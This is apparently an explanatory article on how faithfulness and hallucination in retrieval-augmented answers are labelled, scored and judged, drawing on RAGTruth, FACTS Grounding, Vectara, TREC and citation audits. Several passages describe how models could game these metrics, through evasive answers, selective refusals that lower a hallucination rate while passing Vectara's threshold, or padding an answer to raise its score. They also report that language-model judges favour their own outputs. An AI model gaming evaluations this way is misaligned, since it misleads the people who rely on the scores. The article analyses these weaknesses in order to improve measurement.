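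Seven of the 100 RAGTruth pairs were ambiguous. Seo and colleagues do not say how many others they relabelled, but 50 statements were marked as supported both before and after their review. So for every supported statement they removed or relabelled, they must have found another that the original annotators had wrongly flagged as unsupported. In this small sample, RAGTruth's annotators do not seem too lenient.

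Part of the conflict arises because Seo and colleagues judged single statements, while Yu and colleagues judged whole responses. If annotators overlooked an error in 5% of sentences, and the errors fell independently, about 26% of six-sentence responses would contain at least one, so a low error rate for statements is compatible with a high one for responses. The tenfold rise in spans is harder to explain by the difference in units, and probably also reflects a stricter reading by Yu and colleagues.

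RAGTruth's label error rate therefore depends on the standard used. Under a strict standard, roughly a quarter of responses in the test portion are wrongly marked as free of unsupported content, and the share is smaller under a more lenient one. A detector that highlights text the annotators left unmarked may well be right, even though the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

### Why careful annotators disagree

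*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on labelling entailment, traces disagreement to ambiguous text, unclear guidelines and differences between annotators. It argues that split votes often show that a text has more than one valid reading, and that researchers should model those readings instead of treating the split as noise. That seems right for some faithfulness labels, but other splits occur because one annotator missed a sentence.

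Much of the disagreement between annotators is about how much they may infer from the source. The TRIVIA+ guidelines allow arithmetic, paraphrase and reasoning from the text. For example, an article that says a company picks, packs and ships products supports the claim that the company handles fulfilment logistics. Annotators may look up general terms but not specific facts about people, dates or events. They must therefore reject a sentence that calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar if the article quotes him without giving his job title. Without this rule, one annotator would accept the title as common knowledge and another would reject it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate step for these cases. If the document does not directly support a sentence, annotators decide whether the document and outside knowledge together would verify it.

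Vague wording causes trouble even when the rules are clear. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, a reply named an award won by Ann Veneman, and the document described the same award but called its winner only "she" and "veneman". Three of five annotators marked the reply as unsupported. Seo and colleagues describe a similar case in which a reader has to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. They sorted their 159 ambiguous pairs by main cause:

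| Main cause of ambiguity | Share |
|---|---|
| The document is incomplete or refers to something indirectly | 37.7% |
| The wording has several possible meanings | 29.6% |
| The reader needs knowledge that the document does not supply | 20.1% |
| The verdict depends on rounding or precision | 10.1% |
| Other | 2.5% |

Annotators can also label sentences as ambiguous, but they do not fully agree on those labels either. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked summary sentences that were too unclear to evaluate, and two experts made the final decision on each. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous had a kappa of about 0.73.

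Missed evidence is a different problem, in which the text settles the question but the annotator has not found the relevant passage. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* reports that finding this passage was the slowest part of annotation. Its annotators used a tool that highlighted likely evidence whenever they selected a sentence. Such a tool saves time, but annotators who trust it will miss any evidence it fails to highlight, and the TRIVIA+ guidelines warn against relying on highlighted text alone.

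Reviewing labels a second time can separate missed evidence from real ambiguity, since an annotator who overlooked a passage will usually change the label after seeing it. Seo and colleagues' annotators spent about four minutes per pair on 344 difficult pairs and initially agreed on only 52.4%. The team then reviewed 171 pairs on which the two annotators had differed, to correct plain mistakes before counting the remaining cases as ambiguous.

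## How are labels turned into scores, and why do published rates differ?

After people or programs label the claims in an answer, researchers turn the labels into a score. They may count faulty answers, faulty claims, highlighted spans or bad citations, and the same answer can score poorly on one count and fairly well on another.

### One answer, seven scores

Suppose a user asks an assistant about visiting a museum. The assistant retrieves the museum's visitor page and ticket page, then writes a 100-word answer of four sentences, each containing two claims.

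| Sentence | Source cited | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visitor page | The museum opens at 10 am. (supported) | It closes on Mondays. (supported) |
| 2 | Ticket page | An adult ticket costs £12. (supported) | Children under 12 enter free. (supported) |
| 3 | Ticket page | Students pay £8. (supported) | Tickets are refundable. (baseless) |
| 4 | None | The museum has a café. (supported) | The café serves hot lunches. (baseless) |

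The visitor page mentions the café, so that claim has support even though the sentence cites nothing.

Three common scores ignore citations and compare the answer with everything the search returned:

flagged answers = answers with at least one unsupported claim / all answers

supported claims = claims with support / all claims

span rate = 100 × unsupported spans / words

To compute the faithfulness score in RAGAS, a widely used evaluation program, a language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the retrieved text. A span rate suits collections such as RAGTruth, where annotators highlight the unsupported words.

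The other four scores are about citations. ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, uses an entailment model to check whether the passages cited for a sentence, taken together, support all of it. Let rᵢ be 1 if they do, and 0 if they do not or if sentence i has no citation. For an answer with n sentences,

citation recall = (1/n) Σ rᵢ

citation precision = citations that count / all citations

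A citation counts if its sentence has rᵢ = 1 and the citation is not superfluous. It is superfluous if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations still support the sentence.

ALCE gives no credit for partial support. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe its method, which follows a 2023 study of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang. An assessor compares each sentence with the first passage it cites. The sentence's score sᵢ is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and a sentence without a citation automatically gets 0. Then

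weighted precision = Σ sᵢ / number of cited sentences

weighted recall = Σ sᵢ / n

The museum answer gets these results, assuming one citation in each of the first three sentences and one highlighted span for each baseless claim:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 1 / 1 | 100% |
| Supported claims | 6 / 8 | 0.75 |
| Span rate | 100 × 2 / 100 | 2 per 100 words |
| Citation recall (ALCE) | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 0.50 |
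| Citation precision (ALCE) | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Weighted precision (TREC) | (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.83 |
| Weighted recall (TREC) | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 | 0.63 |

The citation scores differ because of sentences 3 and 4. Sentence 3 earns nothing under ALCE and half a point at TREC. Sentence 4 lowers both recall scores but neither precision score, because it has no citations. TREC's half point is coarse, because a sentence with ten claims gets it whether one or nine of them lack support.

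None of the seven scores distinguishes hallucinations from remarks openly offered as background, so a researcher who wants to count only hallucinations has to remove those remarks first.

The score for a whole test set also depends on how researchers combine the results for individual answers. Suppose the sources support the only claim in one answer and five of the ten claims in another. Averaging the two answers' scores (100% and 50%) gives 75%, but pooling the claims gives 6 of 11, or 55%.

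### Long, empty and evasive answers

If an answer is flagged for containing at least one unsupported claim, longer answers are flagged more often even when the rate of unsupported claims stays the same. For example, if each claim independently has a 2% chance of lacking support, about 18% of ten-claim answers and about 64% of fifty-claim answers are flagged, although the share of supported claims is 98% in both cases.

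A longer answer can also score better while containing the same errors. If the assistant added four more cited sentences to the museum answer, with eight supported claims in another 100 words, both baseless claims would remain, but the share of supported claims would rise from 0.75 to 0.88, weighted precision from 0.83 to 0.93 and weighted recall from 0.63 to 0.81. The span rate would halve.

An empty answer contains no claims, so the share of supported claims is zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to decide what to report. Giving it full marks would reward a system for not answering. The formula works for a vague answer, but it can still give full marks to one that doesn't help the user. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The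 model replies that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too." The report supports the whole reply, but the reply leaves out the costs, geographic limits and effects on wildlife that the user wanted to know about.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues built at Google, uses language models to judge whether each response adequately addresses the request, as well as whether the document supports it. A response that doesn't adequately address the request counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. In the first version of the benchmark, a response was disqualified on this ground only if all three judges agreed that it failed. Disqualifying these responses lowered the nine models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

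This filter probably missed most evasive responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 human-labelled responses. About a third belonged to the class the judges were meant to find, which was probably the inadequate responses. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 37% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Because all three had to agree, the filter could have caught at most 19%.

Penalising every refusal would also penalise models that correctly decline to answer when the document lacks the information. FACTS Grounding mostly avoids this problem because its writers chose requests that the document could answer, so it tests little of what a model does when the evidence is missing.

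Other benchmarks report a second number alongside the main score. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. Its main chart includes only models that summarised at least 95%. This threshold limits the advantage of refusing but does not remove it. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 10 of 100 summaries. If it refuses five of those ten articles, its rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, and it still qualifies for the chart because it summarised 95 of the 100 articles.

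### FACTS Grounding and its change of judges

FACTS Grounding shows how much the choice of judge can affect a score. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them kept private so that developers can't train on them. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long response, and an instruction to use only the document. In one, a user asks how window-washing robots work and how they will affect people who now wash windows for a living. The prompt writers avoided tasks that require mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge, so the scores may overstate how well models do on such work.

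Each judge marks a whole response accurate only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support. The score is the share of accurate responses, averaged over the judges. In January 2025 the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the nine models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental came first with 83.6%, GPT-4o was the median with 78.8%, and OpenAI's o1-preview came last with 61.7%.

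The averages hide large differences between judges. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 68.6% of o1-preview's responses, while GPT-4o passed 49.7% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first on those prompts, but the other two judges ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash first. On average, the judges rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models', which is the reason for using judges from several companies.

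*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version with the same prompts but two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly modified judging prompt. Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, Claude 4 Sonnet had the median score of 56.1%, and o4-mini scored lowest at 29.3%.

The top score was therefore more than nine points lower than in January, although the models were newer. A test that Cheng and colleagues ran on 320 human-labelled responses suggests that stricter judging is the main reason. They report each judge's precision and recall, from which one can work out how many responses it passed:

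| Who judged the 320 responses | Share passed |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 79% |
| The three original judges with the original prompt, on average | 86% |
| The two new judges with the new prompt, on average | 70% |

The new judges would thus have lowered the average score by almost 16 points without any change in the responses. Changing only the judging prompt reduced the share of responses that GPT-5 passed from 88% to 64%.

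Scores fell by about this much for two models that appear to have results from both versions. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the new judges, Cheng and colleagues report 69.9% for Flash and 74.2% for Pro. The comparison is rough, because LLM Stats does not name the judges and the preview may differ from the final model. Still, the lower scores almost certainly do not mean that the models got worse.

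Comparisons within the second version are safer because every model had the same prompts and judges. The 45-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini must mostly reflect differences between the models. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors, with GPT-5.1 at 50.0% compared with 69.6% for GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Small differences near the top are harder to interpret. The four highest scores belong to three Gemini models and GPT-5, and the two judges rank second and third. They may deserve those ranks, but judges favoured their own responses in the first version.

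### Vectara's summaries

Vectara's leaderboard tests a narrower task. The model receives one article and must summarise it in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the information in the article. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is the share of the summaries written by the tested model that count as hallucinated.

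The company replaced its test set in late 2025. The old set had 1,000 articles, and the leading models had become hard to tell apart on it. The new one has about 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a manual page on how an electronic device chooses its boot mode.

On Vectara's new leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Rates were much higher than on the old leaderboard. Vectara had expected this because the new articles were longer and harder, and it had also changed the prompt. A buyer who compared one model's old rate with another's new rate would mostly be comparing the two test sets.

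The same model can also have different rates on different leaderboards. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6% of summaries here and on 31% of responses in FACTS Grounding. Both benchmarks fail a whole response for a single unsupported claim, but FACTS Grounding has more varied requests, counts evasive responses as failures and uses different judges. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

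Models also rank differently from one test to another. GPT-5 came third among 15 models in the second version of FACTS Grounding but was far from the best on Vectara's test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best at summaries, ranked below both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview on LLM Stats' list for FACTS Grounding. One explanation, which these results don't test, is that a small model that stays close to an article's wording may do well at short summaries without being equally good at longer and more varied requests.

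HHEM's errors could also affect how models rank. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from the company, cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for a second leaderboard. That leaderboard's judge is a language model prompted with examples of hallucinations labelled by people. The leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries.

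### TREC and the cost of a thin answer

TREC tests complete systems that find documents, write an answer and cite sources. In 2024, NIST's assessors, working from scratch, compared 6,742 sentences with the passages cited for them. They labelled 2,752 as having full support, 1,652 partial support and 2,338 none. With TREC's weights, these labels average 0.53, while GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs average 0.64.

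TREC judges only the first citation for each sentence, which can lower a score unfairly. In an answer about how Taylor Swift's age affected her relationships, one sentence claimed that her relationship with John Mayer suffered from their age difference and his reputation, and left her feeling taken advantage of. It cited three passages. The first gave their ages and called Mayer a "notorious playboy", so both the human assessor and GPT-4o marked the sentence as partly supported. The other two passages might have supported the rest, but nobody checked them for the score. Thakur and colleagues chose this rule because systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the budget would have covered fewer topics if every passage had to be checked.

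*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the following year's results. The systems received requests several sentences long instead of short queries. One user wanted to understand athletes' pay, inclusion in sport, sport's cultural influence and business side, and how equipment, training and mindset were changing it. Answers could be up to 400 words long. Some teams ran their own search, and others worked from a ranked list of passages that the organisers supplied.

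Assessors scored support for 17 of these requests. The best submission scored 0.84 on both weighted precision and weighted recall, while the middle one scored about 0.41 on weighted recall. Nine of the ten submissions with the highest recall used the organisers' list. This may mean good passages make it easier to write supported sentences, although different teams entered the two tasks.

One submission, grilllab-gpt45-gen, had a weighted precision of 0.51 but a weighted recall of only 0.31. The ratio of the two suggests that about four in ten of its sentences had no citation, which would explain the gap. A company that reported only precision could improve its published score by removing doubtful citations and leaving the claims in place.

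TREC also measures how much of the needed information each answer contains. The organisers compile a list of facts for each request and mark those that a good answer must include. The coverage score is the share of these essential facts that the answer states in full. For 20 submissions, assessors edited the lists and checked the answers by hand. Six of these submissions appear below, each with a support score from human assessors and another from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

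| Submission | Weighted recall, human assessors | Weighted recall, GPT-OSS 120B | Essential facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The submission with the highest support score covered the fewest essential facts of all 20. Its name suggests that it used little or no text from a language model. It may have mostly copied sentences from the passages, which would explain both results. Kun-Third covered the most essential facts, but its support score was less than half the first submission's. The system in the last row did badly on both measures, so there is no fixed trade-off between them.

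A reader choosing a system should therefore look at both scores. An answer that covers 6% of the essential facts is of little use even if its citations are good. If an answer covers 39% but its citations are weak, the reader has to find evidence for much of it.

GPT-OSS 120B gave all six submissions higher support scores than the human assessors did, and the middle submission on its list scored about 0.55. It ranked the submissions in a broadly similar order to the assessors, so a team could use it to compare two of its own systems, but should not compare the model's score for one system with a human score for another.

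### Tests with live web search

TREC's systems search a fixed collection, so everyone can check the same passages later. FACTS Search, part of the FACTS suite that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, uses live web search instead. All models use the Brave search engine to answer 1,884 questions that usually require several steps. For one question, the model must name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, which is *Grave of the Vampire*. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each response with a reference answer and marks it as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

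FACTS Search measures whether answers are factually correct, not whether the search results support them. The parts of the FACTS suite therefore measure different things, although the shared name might suggest otherwise.

Its treatment of refusals is still useful for faithfulness scores. Cheng and colleagues report two shares of correct answers, one out of all questions and one out of those the model attempted, and combine them into F1, their harmonic mean:

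F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, attempted questions | Not attempted | Wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 87.6% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 85.6 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 81.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 89.7% | 22.2% | 8.0% | 78.5 |

The wrong-answer column is the total minus the correct answers and the questions not attempted. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong answers of the three models, but it also has the lowest accuracy and F1. No single score can settle which model to use, because the choice depends on what the user needs. A user who can easily look elsewhere for an answer might prefer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while one who needs an answer to every question would prefer Gemini 3 Pro.

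How questions are selected also affects the results. The team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and filtered some of the rest against earlier Gemini models with search. This kept the test hard, so the scores don't estimate how often a model with search answers ordinary questions correctly.

### Reading the published scores together

The results above look like measurements of one thing, and readers often quote them that way. The table sets out what each one counts.

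| Measure and date | Task | Unit | Judge | Best score | Middle or typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, January 2025 | Long response from a supplied document | Whole response | Three language models | 83.6% accurate | 78.8% |
| FACTS Grounding, December 2025 | The same prompts | Whole response | Two newer language models | 74.2% accurate | 56.1% |
| FACTS Search, December 2025 | Hard questions with web search | Whole answer, compared with a reference | One language model | 83.8% correct | 67.3% |
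| Vectara, late 2025 | Summary of one article | Whole summary | A trained detector | 3.3% hallucinated | Over 10% for several leading models |
| TREC 2025 | Cited answer from a large collection | Sentence and its first citation | Human assessors | 0.84 weighted recall | 0.41 |

All of these scores predate the leading models of late 2026, so the differences in method will be useful for longer than the scores.

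Systems are easiest to compare within one row, where the task, the unit and the judge stay the same. At TREC, weighted recall ranged from below 0.05 to 0.84 with the same assessors, and inconsistency among them could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Differences between rows mostly can't be attributed to the systems. For example, a true, well-supported sentence with no citation scores zero at TREC but passes in FACTS Grounding, so a typical recall of 0.41 at TREC and a typical accuracy of 56.1% in FACTS Grounding do not mean that the TREC systems were less faithful.

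The rates from the legal research audit can't be ranked against Vectara's either, because that audit also counted factual errors.

### Does the source exist?

Many reports of hallucinated citations measure whether the cited work exists, which is a simpler question than whether it supports the claim. The largest such audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

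Their program looked up the title of each reference in two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. Counting the rest as invented would have been a serious mistake, because many were websites, reports or titles the program had misread. Removing references to non-academic sources reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%, and rereading the titles more carefully reduced it to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

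Some real references still had no match, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any single reference as invented. They used the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models:

estimated hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the baseline

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The team estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in these collections for 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. The rates were higher in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing, which fits the team's explanation but doesn't prove that a model invented any particular reference.

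These percentages are small partly because authors find many references without a model and check some of those a model gives them. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models had to suggest references and nobody corrected them. Between 19.9% and 91.4% of those references were hallucinated. The audit counted references in finished papers, while the experiments counted them straight from the model, so the low rate in the audit is not evidence that models rarely invent references.

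A smaller audit shows that an existence check can greatly overstate how many citations are fabricated. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to an existing work. After checking the original bibliographies and searching again by hand, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations first counted as untraceable corresponded to a fabricated reference. The audit program had created most of these apparent fabrications, and nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

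Nine of the 13 were also what İlter calls chimeric references, and an automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine. The audit by Zhao and colleagues relies on titles, so it would miss any false reference that pairs a real title with the wrong authors. They consider such references relatively rare.

Even a perfect check that cited sources exist would not show whether they support the claims. The museum answer would pass because it cites two real web pages, but the ticket page contains nothing about refunds. Systems at TREC have to cite passages from a fixed collection, which all but rules out invented sources, yet the middle submission had a weighted recall of only 0.41. Zhao and colleagues say that real references that do not support the claims they are cited for are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. They did not measure how common the problem is, because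 that would have required reading the cited works as well as looking up their titles.

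## How accurate are automatic judges of support?

The best checkers scored just under 80% in November 2026 on LLM-AggreFact, a public test of programs that check claims against a source. Guessing would score 50%. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Most checkers are entailment models, prompted judges or classifiers that mark unsupported words, and these three types tend to make different mistakes.

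An answer from RAGTruth shows how each of them works. A user asked for an explanation of quartiles, which divide a set of numbers into four equal parts. According to the retrieved passage, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. A model wrote that it "splits the highest 75% of the data", and the annotators highlighted "highest 75%" as a conflict with the passage.

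### Entailment models

An entailment model takes the source as premise and the claim as hypothesis, and returns the probability that the source implies the claim. Here the hypothesis would be "The third quartile splits the highest 75% of the data." If the probability falls below a threshold, the program counts the claim as unsupported. With a long source, the program may compare the claim with each sentence separately and keep the highest score, which can lead it to reject a claim whose evidence is spread over several sentences.

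These models originally learned from general collections of labelled sentence pairs. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), the researchers who first applied them to summaries, in 2019, found that this training transferred poorly. Later developers used fact-checking data or synthetic examples. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic claims, matched GPT-4 in 2024. But on the test set in *InFi-Check* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-4o.

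Entailment models are often stricter than human readers, but checkers that compare texts can be too lenient when the wording overlaps. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that an invented name or number can look supported because the words around it match the passage. Their detector repeats each comparison after removing the best-matching passage or changing details such as punctuation, and treats a match as unreliable if it disappears.

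### Prompted judges

A prompted judge takes instructions, the source and a claim, then outputs a label. At TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time. In the prompt, they suggested the "according to" test and offered the same three labels that the human assessors used.

A judge needs no training data of its own. Developers can add labelled examples to its prompt, but these do not always help. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, adding three examples left a judge's score on TRIVIA+ almost unchanged. The definition of a hallucination in the prompt matters far more, as the experiment with two criteria showed.

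Thakur and colleagues describe three kinds of mistakes by GPT-4o. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence, and labeled sentences that shared only a theme with the passage as "partial support".

### Classifiers that mark words

Kovács and Recski (2025) built LettuceDetect to find unsupported tokens in answers from retrieval-augmented systems. It takes the retrieved text, the question and the answer as one input of up to 4,096 tokens, and calculates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. It marks tokens with a probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring marked tokens into spans. In the quartile answer, it should mark "highest 75%" and leave the rest unmarked.

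It was trained on RAGTruth's answers, with each token labelled 1 if the annotators highlighted it and 0 if not. The larger version has 396 million parameters, which is small enough to check 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU.

Kovács and Recski compared it with other checkers on whole answers from RAGTruth. In the table, precision is the share of answers flagged by the checker that the annotators also flagged, recall is the share of answers flagged by the annotators that the checker found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

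| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Luna, an entailment model adapted to retrieval | 52.7% | 86.1% | 65.4% |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| RAG-HAT, a trained 8-billion-parameter language model | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo missed almost no faulty answers because it flagged so many answers. On business descriptions, its recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%, roughly the same as flagging every description. LettuceDetect had an advantage because it was trained on answers from the same collection and the same models as the test answers. Its F1 was 88.5% on business descriptions but 59.7% on summaries, and it missed 44% of the faulty summaries.

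Its F1 for the exact characters highlighted was 58.9%. People also disagree about where an error starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, used a collection of answers that had each been highlighted by several annotators, and scored each annotator as a detector. Measured against the majority of the other annotators, people averaged an F1 of 65% for characters and 29% for exact spans. The collection is not RAGTruth, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a good detector could reach. Belikova and Rykov also give an example in which one prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit and the scoring rule.

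### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

The largest comparison of an automatic judge with human assessors on cited answers comes from TREC 2024. NIST's assessors labelled 10,907 pairs, each made up of a sentence and the first passage it cited, from 45 submissions on 36 topics. They worked from scratch on 22 topics, but for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
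|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Assessor and GPT-4o chose the same label | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published label counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Average support according to assessors | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Average support according to GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.65 |

With three labels, an exact match of 56% is not much better than the 34% expected by chance. These kappas slightly understate agreement, because they count a disagreement between full and partial support the same as one between full support and none.

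GPT-4o did much better at ranking the submissions. Thakur and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of submissions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, so GPT-4o and the assessors put about nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order. Errors on single sentences partly cancel out over a whole submission, and GPT-4o scored nearly every submission too generously, so its generosity had little effect on their order. A developer could use such a judge to tell which of two clearly different systems cites better, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular citation is good.

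### The 537 disputed pairs

Thakur and colleagues then sampled about 15 disagreements from each topic and had another person label these 537 pairs from scratch.

| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the first assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs first labelled from scratch | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 31% (kappa −0.03) |
| Pairs where the assessor had edited GPT-4o's label | 52% (kappa 0.27) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |

The kappas show that a third reader agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the assessor. They do not estimate how well two people agree on support in general, because the sample contained only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had already disagreed. The third reader could match at most one of them each time, and the easy pairs, on which everyone would have agreed, were missing. A kappa of 0.07 therefore doesn't mean here, as it normally would, that two people agree barely more often than chance.

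GPT-4o was wrong on roughly 22% of the pairs labelled from scratch and the assessors on roughly 30%, assuming that the new reader was always right and that GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed. Some of the assessors' errors were obvious. For example, one assessor marked "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gives both ages. Thakur and colleagues attribute such mistakes to careless reading.

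This result does not show that GPT-4o judges support better than people do. There was only one new reader, who was lenient and chose full support for half of the pairs. The assessors had chosen no support for 47%, and GPT-4o had chosen partial support for about half. The new reader may have preferred GPT-4o's judgments partly because their threshold was closer to the model's than to the assessors'.

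### Does seeing the model's label bias people?

Agreement rose from 56% when assessors labelled from scratch to 72% when they edited existing labels, which suggests that they deferred to those labels. But the two conditions covered different topics, and the topics with existing labels may have been easier. Seeing a label can also help an assessor notice evidence they would have missed.

Assessors who edited GPT-4o's labels may have deferred to them on borderline cases. Pairs that GPT-4o labelled as full support and the assessor labelled as no support were about equally common when assessors worked from scratch (5.9%) and when they edited (6.3%). So assessors kept overruling what looked to them like gross errors, and the extra agreement with editing probably came from smaller differences that they let stand. Giving the same pairs to two groups, one with the labels and one without, could settle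 the question.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check news summaries from two older benchmarks. Two members of the team then re-judged 141 summaries on which the models and the original human label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the original label, the two reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one benchmark and 87% on the other.

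The adjudicators had seen each model's verdict, its reasons and the words it flagged, but they did not always side with the models. When only one model disagreed with the original label, they accepted its verdict in 29 of the 34 cases where it judged the summary unfaithful, but in only one of the 23 where it judged the summary faithful. The model may usually have found a real error in the 34 cases, since one unsupported detail is enough to make a summary unfaithful. Or the adjudicators may have been persuaded by a quoted phrase and a confident explanation. The design can't separate these explanations, so the study is weak evidence that the original annotators were wrong as often as it suggests.

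### Models that agree with each other

A second model is not an independent check on the first. Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the pairs labelled from scratch and 0.46 on the edited ones, while its kappa with the assessors was below zero on both. Both models chose partial support about half the time, although they come from different companies.

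A judge can look much more accurate than it is when the labels used to test it come from a similar model. On TRIVIA+, a judge that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 against human labels and 0.93 against labels written by a language model. The model-written labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time, exactly the accuracy of the same judge without examples, so they probably came from the same model. A detector built on a different model, Mistral 7B, and trained on human labels had an F1 of 0.66 against human labels and only 0.71 against the model-written ones. Testing a judge against labels from a similar model mostly measures how consistent the two models are.

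Judges can also favour answers by their own model, as they did by about 3% in the first version of FACTS Grounding.

### Errors that checkers miss

An overall score can hide a near-total failure on one kind of error. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, built a detector that hides each word of an answer and looks for the part of the source that best predicts it. If even the best match is weak, the detector marks the word as unsupported. They tested it on questions and summaries from RAGTruth and measured the share of highlighted characters that it found:

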